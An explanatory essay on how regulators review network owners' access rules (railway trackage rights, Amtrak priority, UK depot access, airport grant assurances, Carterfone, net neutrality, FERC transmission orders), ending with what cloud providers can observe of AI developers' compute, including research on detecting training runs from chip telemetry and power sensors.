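Trackage rights let one railway, the tenant, run its trains over a line that belongs to another, the host. Trains' *Trackage rights* gives an example from California, where the Southern Pacific's line through the Tehachapi Mountains left no room for its rival, the Santa Fe, to build a second one. In 1900 the two companies agreed to share the line and split the cost of maintenance and dispatching, as their successors, Union Pacific and BNSF, still do.

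Suppose a railway wants to run a daily coal train over 100 miles of a rival's track. It first negotiates a contract that sets the route, the price and whether it may serve customers along the way. It then needs permission from the Surface Transportation Board (STB), the federal agency that regulates competition between railways. For routine deals, it only has to file a notice. Even temporary rights to pass through, which last no more than a year, normally can't take effect until 30 days after the notice (STB, 2021). Railways usually have to give the STB a copy of the contract, so outsiders can read many of these contracts, often with the price blacked out.

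Next the tenant prepares its crews. Federal safety rules require an engineer to know the host's operating rules and the line itself, including its signals and speed limits. Until the engineer qualifies, someone who knows the line has to ride along. A tenant with several hosts must learn several sets of rules. In the late 1990s the commuter service VRE had access agreements with three freight railways and relied on contractors for expertise. Its own staff had not tried to qualify on the hosts' rules.

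The locomotives must also work with the host's equipment. Many main lines use positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if its crew misses a signal. A 2018 letter from the Federal Railroad Administration, *Revised Positive Train Control Guidance Regarding Interoperability Testing, Operations and Maintenance Manuals*, covers how hosts and tenants test their systems together and who is responsible for what. Federal rules like these are a minimum, so a host can set a speed limit below the legal maximum but can't excuse a tenant from a brake test.

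Once the train reaches the line, the crew needs permission from the host's dispatcher to enter each stretch of track. The dispatcher also decides which train waits when two meet on a single track. Many contracts require the host to treat the tenant's trains like its own of the same class. If a tenant's engineer breaks a rule, the host can typically investigate and demand that the tenant keep that engineer off the line. For serious errors, such as passing a stop signal, federal rules require the employer to suspend the engineer's certificate, and the engineer can appeal to a federal review board.

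Companies usually take disputes about what their contract means to an arbitrator or a court. The STB has more influence over whether the tenant can use the line at all. In *Thompson v. Texas Mexican Railway* (1946), a host had ended a trackage contract and wanted its tenant to leave. The Supreme Court held that the tenant's trains could keep running until the STB's predecessor approved the end of the service. A host's contractual right to end the arrangement by giving notice is therefore weaker than it looks, except for temporary rights, which expire on a fixed date.

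Regulators have also required trackage rights as a condition of approving mergers. When Union Pacific and Missouri Pacific merged in 1982, the STB's predecessor gave a third railway access to lines linking Omaha, Lincoln and Topeka with Kansas City, so that grain shippers would still have a choice of railway. When Union Pacific bought that third railway six years later, the regulator required Union Pacific to give another company the same access.

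The STB can also order a host to share tracks in and around a terminal if sharing is practicable, serves the public interest and doesn't substantially impair the host's own business. If the companies can't agree on terms, the STB sets them. Union Pacific had run commuter trains in Chicago for decades under a contract with Metra, a public agency. In March 2025 Metra asked the STB for rights to use three of Union Pacific's lines to keep the service running. The STB granted them six months later, in *Commuter Rail Division of the Regional Transportation Authority d/b/a Metra* (2025).

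### Amtrak's right to go first

Amtrak, the national passenger railway, runs most of its trains on freight companies' tracks. Except in an emergency, federal law since 1973 has given its trains preference over freight "in using a rail, line, junction, or crossing" (quoted in the Justice Department's 2024 complaint). The freight companies' dispatchers apply this rule many times a day, usually with nobody from Amtrak or the government watching.

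Amtrak blames interference from freight trains for 850,000 minutes (about 590 days) of delay in 2024, according to AJC's *DOJ, Norfolk Southern settle case over Amtrak delays on route through Atlanta* (2025). In July 2024 the Justice Department sued Norfolk Southern over delays to the Crescent, which runs between New York and New Orleans. In one incident, dispatchers made an Amtrak train wait for three freight trains to pass, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Norfolk Southern's freight trains cause chronic delays for Amtrak*. Another train, 10 miles from New Orleans, lost nearly an hour behind a slow freight train.

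The two sides also read the law differently. Freight companies often argue that they comply as long as Amtrak's trains run on time or close to it, as Fortune (2024) reported. Amtrak reads the law as giving its trains priority each time they meet a freight train. On Amtrak's reading, a freight company breaks the law if it makes an Amtrak train wait for three freight trains, even if the train still arrives on time because the timetable has slack.

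Only the Attorney General, not Amtrak, can sue to enforce the preference law. The 2024 suit was the second of its kind since Amtrak's founding, according to Stephens (2025), in *Justice Department, Norfolk Southern settle lawsuit over Amtrak's Crescent*. The first was in 1979. A bill in the House of Representatives (2025) would let Amtrak sue on its own. Since 2008, Amtrak has also been able to complain to the STB about persistently late trains. It filed such a complaint against Union Pacific over the Sunset Limited, and the two companies settled in August 2025, as Railway-News reported.

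In a September 2025 settlement, Norfolk Southern agreed to give Amtrak's trains the highest priority, train its employees to do so and involve supervisors in approving exceptions, according to Mass Transit's *US DOJ settles with Norfolk Southern over Amtrak priority on the Crescent* (2025). A vice president must certify each year that the company is complying. These terms make dispatchers' choices easier to check afterwards than they were under the law alone.

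The Justice Department reported that delay minutes on the Crescent fell by 53% from 2024 to 2025, after it sued. Other causes may have contributed, and the government never proved its allegations. But a fall that large suggests that the host could have given the trains more priority before the lawsuit. Rail Passengers Association's *Happening Now* pointed out that because both disputes ended in settlements, nobody has ruled on exactly what "preference" requires. Norfolk Southern's dispatchers now work under stricter terms, while other freight companies can keep following their own reading of the law.

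### Published rules and appeals in Europe

Directive 2012/34/EU, the main EU law on railway access, requires the company that manages the tracks to publish its rules in a network statement before train operators commit to using the tracks. The statement describes the lines, the conditions for using them, the charges and how the manager will allocate capacity when operators ask for more than it has. The manager must first consult interested companies, then publish the statement at least four months before the deadline for requesting capacity.

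An operator that believes the track manager has treated it unfairly can appeal to a national regulator, which must be independent of both track managers and train operators. The operator can challenge the wording of the network statement as well as a particular decision, so it can appeal before a bad rule stops it from running a train. The regulator must decide within six weeks of receiving all the information it needs. Its decision binds both sides, though a court can review it. The regulator can also impose fines, and it can act without a complaint if it finds discrimination.

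Similar rules apply to depots. A depot operator whose group dominates the local train market must give written reasons for refusing another company access and point to workable alternatives. Britain kept most of these rules when it left the EU. Under its own Railways Act 1993, the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), can go further and order a depot's operator to sign an access contract.

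### The Temple Mills decision

Eurostar has been the only passenger operator in the Channel Tunnel since it opened in 1994. It also runs Temple Mills in east London, the only depot that trains can reach from the line between London and the tunnel, according to LBC's *Virgin Trains granted track access for new Channel Tunnel routes from 2030*. Virgin and three other companies wanted to start competing services and needed somewhere to maintain their trains. Between August 2024 and March 2025, each asked ORR to order Eurostar to let it use the depot.

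Eurostar first disputed the procedure, arguing in *Application by VTE Holdings Limited (VTE) for Directions Under Section 17* (2024) that its own published process for requesting access to the depot should be the main route. Replying for the regulator, ORR, Biggar (2025) found in *Applications by Evolyn and VTE Holdings Limited for directions under Section 17* that nothing in the Act required a company to exhaust the owner's process first. Eurostar could keep negotiating while ORR considered the case. Missing details did not invalidate the applications either, since the applicants said they needed information from Eurostar to supply them.

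ORR then had to find out whether the depot had room, which Eurostar knew far more about than anyone else. Consultants hired by ORR concluded that there was some spare capacity. ORR invited evidence against that finding, then decided that the depot had room for one newcomer or for Eurostar to expand, but not both.

Virgin planned to maintain 12 trains in a space equal to 1.6 of the depot's maintenance tracks. Each train would run about 1,600 km a day and need maintenance every 50,000 km, or roughly once a month. One of the 12 would therefore be due every two or three days, and ORR thought the space could easily handle that.

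Eurostar wanted an extra maintenance track every night to run eight more services a day by 2030. It also warned that sharing the site with a second company would make it harder to cope when something went wrong. In *Applications for access to Temple Mills International Depot (TMI)* (Tobyn, 2025), ORR agreed that this was a fair point but not that it made sharing unworkable. Because ORR has a legal duty to promote competition, it set "a high bar" for evidence that a depot is full. It also compared how each company would use the space. Virgin planned 40 services a day, counting each direction separately, while Eurostar's firm plans added at most 15 by 2035.

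On 30 October 2025, ORR approved Virgin's application and rejected the other three. Virgin showed the clearest evidence of backing from investors and a train manufacturer, and the depot had no room for a second new operator.

Even after the decision in Virgin's favour, the two companies needed a contract before Virgin could use the depot. Biggar (2025), in *Decision on access to Temple Mills International Depot (TMI)*, gave them until 19 December to send ORR an agreed draft. The following August, ORR was still helping them reach an agreement, according to its *Green light for Virgin Trains international services* (2026). *Virgin shows first cross-Channel train and plans 20 daily services* (Ingham, 2026) reports that they had signed one by early October 2026. That was almost two years after Virgin applied, but Virgin doesn't plan to run trains until 2030, so it had time to wait.

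ORR's powers are also limited. Its *Rail regulator opens door to future international train services* (2025) notes that ORR can order access for light maintenance but not for heavy repairs. ORR can add a condition to Virgin's contract that withdraws the depot space if Virgin makes too little progress, but it has no such power over Eurostar, which occupies the depot under a government lease.

### Britain's narrower appeal

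The UK government plans to weaken this kind of review on most of the national network. Its Railways Bill, which was still before Parliament in November 2026, would create Great British Railways (GBR), a public body that would manage the tracks and run most passenger trains. GBR would decide which other operators could use its network and what they paid. About 40 organisations outside GBR would depend on those decisions, and they currently account for roughly a quarter of the distance trains travel, according to ORR (2025).

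ORR now approves access contracts itself. Under the bill it would only hear appeals, and would have to apply the principles courts use in judicial review, the procedure for challenging public bodies. It would ask whether GBR had acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and could not overturn a decision just because it preferred a different outcome. Burges Salmon's *The Railways Bill* (2026) explains that ORR could cancel a flawed decision and send it back to GBR, with or without directions, but could substitute its own decision only if GBR had made a legal error and just one lawful answer remained. ORR would also no longer have a duty to promote competition when deciding these appeals.

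The bill keeps the existing rules for depots, the Channel Tunnel and the high-speed line to it, so it would not have changed the Temple Mills procedure. But if the new test had applied, Virgin would probably have lost. ORR called Eurostar's case for keeping the space thorough and evidence-based, and a company can rationally want to keep its depot for its own growth. Virgin won because ORR weighed the competing plans for itself and preferred Virgin's.

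Parliament's Transport Committee called the proposed appeal "overly narrow", because GBR would allocate track to companies that compete with its own trains. The Rail Delivery Group, an industry body, objected that GBR could judge its own decisions. Freight operators raised similar concerns, according to Global Railway Review. In February 2026 opposition MPs proposed letting ORR decide appeals "on the facts and the law" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 67*, 2026), but the bill still had the judicial review test in November. The government replies that one body has to plan the whole network, and that a regulator able to remake each decision would end up doing the planning itself.

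The planned rules are stricter for ticket sales, where GBR would both sell tickets and run the computer systems that rival sellers need. A draft code described by ORR (2026) would require GBR to give those rivals fair and non-discriminatory access and to manage its conflicts of interest. ORR could investigate complaints and issue binding orders. An independent ticket website might therefore have better protection against GBR than a freight company that needs its tracks.

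### Grant conditions at American airports

Most American airports with scheduled flights belong to cities, counties or other public authorities. Nearly all of these owners have taken federal money for runways and other works, and in return have accepted conditions called grant assurances. The most important requires the owner to make the airport available "on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination" to every kind of aviation. The owner may set conditions necessary for safe and efficient operation, but may ban a type of flying only if the ban is necessary for safety or to serve the public's need for air travel. Another assurance bars the owner from giving one business an exclusive right to operate there.

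The owner still writes many rules, such as how much insurance a flight school must carry or where aircraft may park. Its managers interpret these rules and can remove a tenant that breaks them. But an airport owner has less control over traffic than a host railway does, because air traffic controllers work under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some airports compete with their own tenants to sell fuel. They can charge a rival high rent, within the limits the assurances set, but they can't tell the controllers to make that rival's customers wait.

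Suppose an airport bars one flight school from the runway at weekends but lets another continue. The excluded school can file a complaint with the FAA under Part 16 of the agency's regulations if it is directly and substantially affected and has first tried to settle the matter with the airport. Once the FAA accepts the complaint, the airport has 20 days to answer, and each side then has 10 days for a further reply. An FAA director is supposed to decide within 120 days after that, though the agency can extend the deadline. The loser can appeal to a more senior FAA official, and then to a federal appeals court.

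The airport would have to give a reason for treating the two schools differently, such as a safety record or a difference in their aircraft. If the FAA finds the reason inadequate, it can order the airport to correct the rule and can withhold future grants, but a small school could go out of business before it won. The FAA can't award the school damages, and courts have generally not let tenants sue directly to enforce the assurances.

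The FAA can also start a Part 16 case itself, as it did over rules in Naples, Florida, and Santa Monica, California. The Naples airport authority banned an older and noisier class of small jets after studying how their noise affected residents. The FAA decided that the ban was unreasonable and made the airport ineligible for grants. In *City of Naples Airport Authority v. FAA* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the FAA had the power to judge whether the ban was reasonable, but found that the agency lacked substantial evidence that it was unreasonable, so the ban stayed in place.

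In 2008 Santa Monica barred aircraft that approach the runway at 121 knots or more, which kept out many business jets. The city argued that a fast jet could run off the end of the runway into nearby houses. The FAA found that the city hadn't shown a risk serious enough to justify a total ban, and proposed a bed of crushable material to stop aircraft that overrun the runway. The agency also went to court to block the ban while the case continued, so jet operators kept their access during the three years it took. The appeals court upheld the FAA's decision in *City of Santa Monica v. FAA* (2011).

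Both owners gave reasons unrelated to favouring a business of their own, and both had to defend them with evidence. Santa Monica eventually negotiated a way out of the regime. Under a 2017 settlement with the FAA, it must keep the airport open until the end of 2028 and may then close it.

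## How telephone and electricity regulators came to review network owners' rules

American telephone companies used to file their rules with a federal regulator along with their prices, and owners of electricity transmission lines still do. The filed document, called a tariff, is public, and customers can challenge a rule in it without waiting for the company to cut them off. If the regulator finds the rule unlawful, it can remove the rule for all customers.

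The legal test is nearly the same in both industries. Under the Communications Act of 1934 and the Federal Power Act of 1935, a company's charges and practices must be "just and reasonable", and it may not discriminate unduly between customers. Telephone companies were common carriers, so they had to serve anyone who asked on those terms. Anyone who thought a telephone rule failed the test could complain to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC could hold a hearing, order the company to drop the rule, and write a replacement itself. The losing side could appeal to a federal appeals court.

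Regulators came to rely on four safeguards, which they added at different times.

| Safeguard | Telephones after 1975 | Internet providers under the 2015 and 2024 rules | Electricity in regions with an independent operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published rules | Tariffs and federal technical standards | Provider had to disclose its practices | Tariff filed with the regulator |
| Standard of review | Harm to the network or to other people | Reasonable network management | Just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory |
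| Equal treatment of the owner's own business | Same technical standards for the owner's equipment | No paid or in-house priority | Same tariff, with separate grid and sales staff |
| Independent operator | No | No | Yes |

### A plastic cup on a telephone

AT&T's Bell System supplied most Americans' telephone service and made and owned their telephones. From 1911, its tariff banned customers from attaching anything the company hadn't supplied. The online History of Computer Communications notes that the Bell companies thought the ban applied even to a plastic cover on the directory in a public phone booth.

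The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby couldn't overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T claimed the right to suspend or end the service of anyone who used one, and some dealers stopped selling the device after AT&T warned them. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC took seven years to reject the complaint and spent more than four of them considering its final decision.

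The FCC accepted that AT&T couldn't reasonably ban a device that didn't impair telephone service, and it found that the cup did no physical damage to the network. But it considered the cup harmful to the public because when users pressed it to their faces for privacy, the person at the other end heard a quieter and slightly distorted voice.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). It reasoned that the device affected only the two people on the call, and that a customer could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The ban therefore interfered with customers' right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

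Under this test, the owner needs evidence that the use harms someone outside the conversation. Disliking the use or thinking the customer would be better off without it isn't enough. An AI developer whose test attack stays inside its own replica network could similarly argue that the attack harms no one else.

The D.C. Circuit also noted that, during the dispute, AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while the cup's maker couldn't sell a competing product until the FCC allowed it. The court called this "inherently unfair", especially when the FCC was slow, but didn't need to decide the point.

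### Carterfone

After the ruling, the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that didn't harm its staff, its network or other customers. AT&T rewrote its tariff in 1957 but still banned devices that linked the telephone system to another communications system.

Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold such a device, the Carterfone, from 1959. When an operator placed a telephone handset in its cradle, the caller could talk to someone on a two-way radio, for instance on an oil rig. AT&T threatened to suspend service on lines that used it, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Carter brought an antitrust suit, but the courts left it to the FCC, as the expert body, to decide whether the tariff was reasonable.

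AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the telephone system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that if customers attached their own equipment, nobody would be clearly responsible for faults, and equipment makers would resist network improvements that made their products obsolete.

These are serious arguments, and the FCC had accepted similar ones in the 1940s and 1950s. By the 1960s, its staff wanted details. The economic historian Peter Temin recounts that Bernard Strassburg, a senior FCC official, required AT&T to explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, and didn't accept inconvenience to the device's own users as an answer.

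AT&T couldn't show such damage. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. The ban was also discriminatory, since AT&T allowed its own equipment for connecting telephones to radios. AT&T could still ban devices that caused harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest. It could revise those standards when it improved the network, and customers would then have to adapt their equipment or stop using it.

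The commissioners added that the ban had been unlawful ever since AT&T introduced it. It didn't matter whether AT&T had known that the Carterfone was harmless, because it had banned the device without finding out. The FCC had let the tariff take effect, but AT&T couldn't rely on that as approval, because it had written the rule itself.

### From a veto to technical standards

AT&T kept much of its control for several years after it lost its ban. Under new tariffs that the FCC let take effect at the start of 1969, customers could connect their own equipment only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied and charged for. AT&T's own telephones didn't need one. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision, dissented from the FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968).

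State regulators then looked for evidence of harm. In 1973 their national association, NARUC, and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment. It concluded that such equipment had clearly reduced the quality of telephone service. But according to History of Computer Communications, the data came from AT&T, which wanted the Carterfone decision reversed. A list of faults in customers' equipment also doesn't show how often AT&T's own equipment failed, or whether the faults affected other customers.

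In 1975 the FCC replaced the protective device with a registration programme. A manufacturer tested its product against published electrical limits and registered it, and customers could then plug it in without asking AT&T. The programme also covered the telephone companies' own equipment. The rules defined harm as danger to telephone company workers, damage to company equipment, errors in billing machines, or worse service for people who weren't on the call. The last item closely follows *Hush-A-Phone*.

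The same rules limit how a telephone company can suspend service. If a customer's equipment harms the network, or the company reasonably decides that harm is imminent, it can cut the customer off temporarily. It must warn the customer first where practicable, and otherwise notify them promptly. It must also let the customer try to fix the problem and must explain how to complain to the FCC. A cloud provider could adopt nearly all of this procedure and still be able to act in an emergency.

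The evidence that technical standards worked is fairly strong. Customers connected answering machines, fax machines and modems from many manufacturers, and the serious damage to the network that AT&T had predicted didn't follow. Engineers could settle most questions about a device by measuring voltage and signal strength before anyone plugged it in. Regulators could also apply the test to other network owners. The First Circuit (1977), another federal appeals court, described how the FCC had used it to reject a blanket ban by the telephone company in Puerto Rico.

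The process was slow, however. The FCC adopted registration almost 27 years after Hush-A-Phone's maker complained. A ruling on one device didn't open the network, because AT&T could comply with it and write a new obstacle into the next tariff. That changed when the FCC wrote the technical conditions itself.

### Which companies are common carriers?

The FCC later tried to apply similar limits to internet providers through net neutrality rules, which it adopted in 2015, repealed in 2017 and revived in 2024. The rules classed the providers as common carriers and banned them from blocking or slowing lawful content, or giving some traffic priority for payment or to help an affiliated company. Customers could also attach any device that didn't harm the network, much as they could under *Carterfone*.

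The bans on blocking and slowing had an exception for reasonable network management. A provider needed a mainly technical reason, such as relieving congestion or stopping an attack, and had to tailor its response to that purpose. It couldn't slow a rival's video service to protect its own television business and call that network management.

An earlier dispute shows how a regulator might test such a claim. In 2008 the FCC ordered the internet provider Comcast to stop interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. Comcast said it was managing congestion. The FCC pointed out that Comcast interfered whether or not the network was congested, and singled out particular programs instead of the heaviest users. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the order without deciding whether Comcast had behaved reasonably, because the FCC hadn't shown that it had authority over Comcast's conduct.

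The 2024 rules failed for a similar reason. The Communications Act distinguishes a "telecommunications service", which carries what the customer sends without changing it, from an "information service", which lets customers store, process or retrieve information. Only a telecommunications service can make a company a common carrier. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that internet providers offer only an information service, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). The FCC therefore has no general power over how internet providers treat traffic unless Congress changes the law.

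The FCC had changed the classification several times under different administrations, according to Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC’s net neutrality regulations*. Courts had usually deferred to the FCC's current reading of the law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what such laws mean, so a future FCC can't easily restore the rules by reclassifying the companies again.

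The ruling left state laws such as California's in place. The judges did not address whether it is fair for a network owner to slow a rival's traffic, because they only had to decide which kind of service the companies sell. A cloud provider would be even harder to bring under these telephone rules, because its business is storing and processing information.

There is little evidence on how well the exception for network management would have worked. The 2015 rules were in force for only about three years, and the Sixth Circuit put the 2024 rules on hold before striking them down.

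### Separating the grid from the power plants

Electricity regulators faced a more direct conflict of interest. A typical American utility owned both power plants and the transmission lines that its competitors needed. If an independent plant offered a nearby town cheaper power, the utility could refuse to carry it by claiming that its lines were full, and only the utility's own staff knew whether this was true. The utility could also quote a high price, or take so long to study the request that the town gave up.

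In 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, issued Order No. 888. According to the Energy Bar Association's *Electric Utility Regulation Committee Report*, utilities had to offer competitors transmission comparable to their own, price it separately from power, and keep the staff who ran the grid apart from the staff who sold electricity.

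FERC also wrote a standard tariff that set minimum terms for every utility. A utility that wrote its own tariff could have hidden obstacles in details such as deadlines or rules about who pays for a study. A common text made such obstacles easier to spot. Each utility also had to use the tariff for its own wholesale sales, so a bad term could hurt its business too.

A companion order required utilities to post the available capacity of their lines on a public electronic system and barred their grid staff from giving sales staff information that competitors lacked. FERC considered both measures necessary to prevent discrimination. Without them, competitors couldn't tell whether a line was really full, and the utility's traders could learn about a competitor's plans from its request for transmission.

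FERC relied on a separation within each utility instead of making utilities sell their lines or put them in a separate company. After three years, it concluded that this hadn't been enough. Utilities still had the motive and opportunity to favour their own plants, and outsiders could rarely prove it. A grid manager could delay a competitor's request, or estimate a line's capacity a little too cautiously, without breaking an obvious rule.

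FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (Order No. 2000, 1999) encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to an operator that had to be independent of everyone who generated or sold power. The operator alone would run the grid and provide transmission service in its region. Utilities that did so still owned the lines and earned money from them, but no longer decided whose power could use them.

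FERC (2000) wanted every owner of transmission lines to join a regional transmission organization. FindLaw's *Rules Spurring Formation of Regional Transmission Organizations* reported that membership was voluntary but encouraged with financial incentives. Independent operators now serve about two-thirds of American electricity demand, while utilities still run the grid in most of the Southeast and much of the West. FERC tightened the standard tariff in 2007 because the original had left too many opportunities for discrimination, and it affirmed the changes in *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2008).

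This history is good evidence that separating staff wasn't enough, because the regulator that had tried it said so. There is also some evidence for independent operators. The economists Erin Mansur and Matthew White found that electricity trading became considerably more efficient after a group of Midwestern companies joined PJM, the operator for much of the eastern United States, in 2004. But they studied a change in how companies traded power, so their result doesn't directly show that PJM treated requests for access more fairly.

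### Connecting data centres to PJM's grid

PJM runs a grid that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., but it owns neither the lines nor the power plants. Its members, including utilities, plant owners and large customers, debate proposed rules in committees before PJM files them with FERC. A member that loses the debate can object when PJM files the rule or file a complaint later.

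Some data centres want to connect directly to a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. Amazon had a co-located data centre at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 2024 PJM asked FERC to approve an agreement that would have raised the data centre's supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, opposed the agreement, according to Utility Dive. FERC rejected it in its *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024).

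Three weeks later Constellation, which owns the largest nuclear fleet in the country, complained to FERC about PJM's tariff. PJM had published guidance on co-location, but it wasn't part of the tariff and FERC (2025) described it as non-binding, so the local utilities that owned the lines could make their own demands. Constellation accused them of "unilaterally blocking" projects. It said Exelon had refused to complete a connection at Constellation's LaSalle plant in Illinois, which could cost Constellation $19 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Constellation files complaint to FERC*. Exelon replied that it would argue for fair policies that kept the grid reliable.

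In February 2025 FERC combined the complaint with its own inquiry. It ordered PJM and the utilities to show that the tariff was still lawful or explain how they would fix it. PJM defended the tariff but conceded that some of its rules could be clearer.

FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) came that December, almost 13 months after the complaint. FERC found the tariff unjust and unreasonable because it didn't make clear what companies had to do to connect a data centre to a plant. Their treatment also varied from one utility to another. Having an independent operator, PJM, hadn't prevented this, because PJM's published rules didn't cover decisions that the utilities still made.

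Constellation had asked FERC to put PJM's guidance into the tariff. FERC refused because PJM had withdrawn the guidance and because the guidance lacked some terms FERC thought necessary. FERC instead ordered new types of transmission service, so that a data centre willing to limit how much it drew from the grid wouldn't need upgrades it might never use.

The utilities also had a legitimate concern that households and other customers would have to pay more if data centres paid nothing for the grid. Even a data centre that takes all its power from the plant next door benefits from the grid, which keeps the electrical frequency steady and helps to restart plants after a blackout. FERC required someone to pay for these services on the data centre's behalf. It also required the owner of an existing plant to pay for any grid upgrades needed to protect other customers, and to wait until they were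 finished before supplying a data centre. As in *Carterfone*, the network owner's fear of harm became a published condition that customers could meet.

FERC then checked how PJM carried out the order. PJM tried to change FERC's definition of a co-located data centre in its new tariff, and FERC rejected the change in April 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection* (2026). In June, FERC upheld most of its December decision, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) reports. This follow-up makes it harder for an operator to replace a forbidden rule with a slightly better one, as AT&T did in 1969.

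### Who has to prove what

Under the Federal Power Act, a company proposing a new rule must show that the rule is just and reasonable, and anyone challenging an existing rule must prove that it isn't.

FERC can also delay a new rule for up to five months while it investigates. In July 2026 PJM proposed a one-time purchase of new generating capacity, mainly because data centres were using so much power. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that FERC approved much of the plan but suspended it until 28 February 2027 so that the companies could argue in writing about who should pay. AWS's standard agreement gives customers no such delay before a new usage rule binds them.

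PJM also wanted to connect large users that hadn't arranged new power supplies to match their demand, on condition that it could cut their supply ahead of a grid emergency. FERC rejected this in October. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, FERC found that the plan appeared to discriminate against large users and that it intruded on the states' authority over retail customers. But FERC let PJM set up a register of users that need 50 megawatts or more. An independent operator like PJM needs review too, because it can write a rule that treats one group of customers unfairly even though it has no power plants to favour.

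Challenging an existing rule is harder. PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large users it couldn't supply reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026 because the monitor hadn't shown that PJM's rules were unlawful without that power, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. FERC did acknowledge that the monitor had raised important issues. Since the monitor failed despite its expertise and access to PJM's data, a small customer will probably struggle too, unless FERC opens its own inquiry, as it did after Constellation's complaint.

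In June, FERC extended that approach by ordering every grid operator under its authority to justify its rules for large users or propose new ones. The operators filed their proposals on 16 November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review.

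## What a provider can see and stop on its own machines

Telephone engineers could measure a device's voltage and signal strength to find out whether it would harm the network. A cloud provider has no comparable test for most of its usage policy, because the policy concerns what customers use the machines for, and the provider mostly sees how heavily they use them.

### What a provider records

A provider knows who pays the bill, which machines the customer has and for how long. It also measures power draw and the traffic between machines to find faults. From six interviews with commercial providers in 2023 and 2024, Heim and colleagues found that providers often also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't normally keep or inspect a customer's code or data.

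A provider can use these records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The developer can't have performed more than about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the actual total would be lower, about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assume in a similar calculation. The provider can therefore tell whether the developer had enough computing to train a model of a certain size, but not whether it trained one.

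| | Capacity lease | Managed model service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and billing | The AI developer's | Each downstream customer's too |
| Chip hours and power | Visible | Visible |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and addresses | The same, plus each request to the model |
| Prompts and answers | Not seen by default | Pass through the provider's systems, which may store them |
| Model weights | On the provider's machines, but not normally inspected | Provider holds a copy |
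| Purpose of a training run | Not seen | Not seen, since the provider receives a finished model |

In a capacity lease, the provider could often look at what runs on its machines but mostly chooses not to. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) points out that without special protection, prompts, answers and weights sit unencrypted in a machine's memory while the model runs. Anyone with enough control over the machine can read them. A developer without that protection relies on the provider's contract and the discipline of the provider's staff.

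Network records are probably the most useful records for enforcing rules about harm to outsiders. When a model attacks the developer's own replica of a bank, the provider sees traffic between leased machines. If the model reaches a real bank, the provider can see connections to the bank's address. It can't read the encrypted messages and might not be able to tell an attack from a burst of ordinary visits, but it knows which connections to ask the developer about.

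### Telling training from inference

Researchers have tried to learn more from the same kinds of signals. Most of their work tests whether an observer can tell training from inference (running a finished model to answer prompts). They want governments to be able to check compliance with limits on training, and some proposals would have cloud providers do the checking.

Training leaves physical traces because it involves more steps than inference. During inference, data passes forward through the model to produce an answer. In training, the chips also work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. They then update the weights, which mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so their power use briefly dips.

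Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that detects training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, some on servers with eight data-centre chips. The classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling training from other work, and mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. On undisguised work, it was at least 99% accurate even for a type of chip left out of its training data. These results hold only if the tenant can't alter the readings, which is hard to ensure in a capacity lease because the tenant may run the software that collects them.

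A provider can avoid this problem by measuring power from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available AI models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The models were small by current standards, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. A provider that owns the servers could install such sensors itself, whereas a government inspector would need permission. A large site would need thousands of them.

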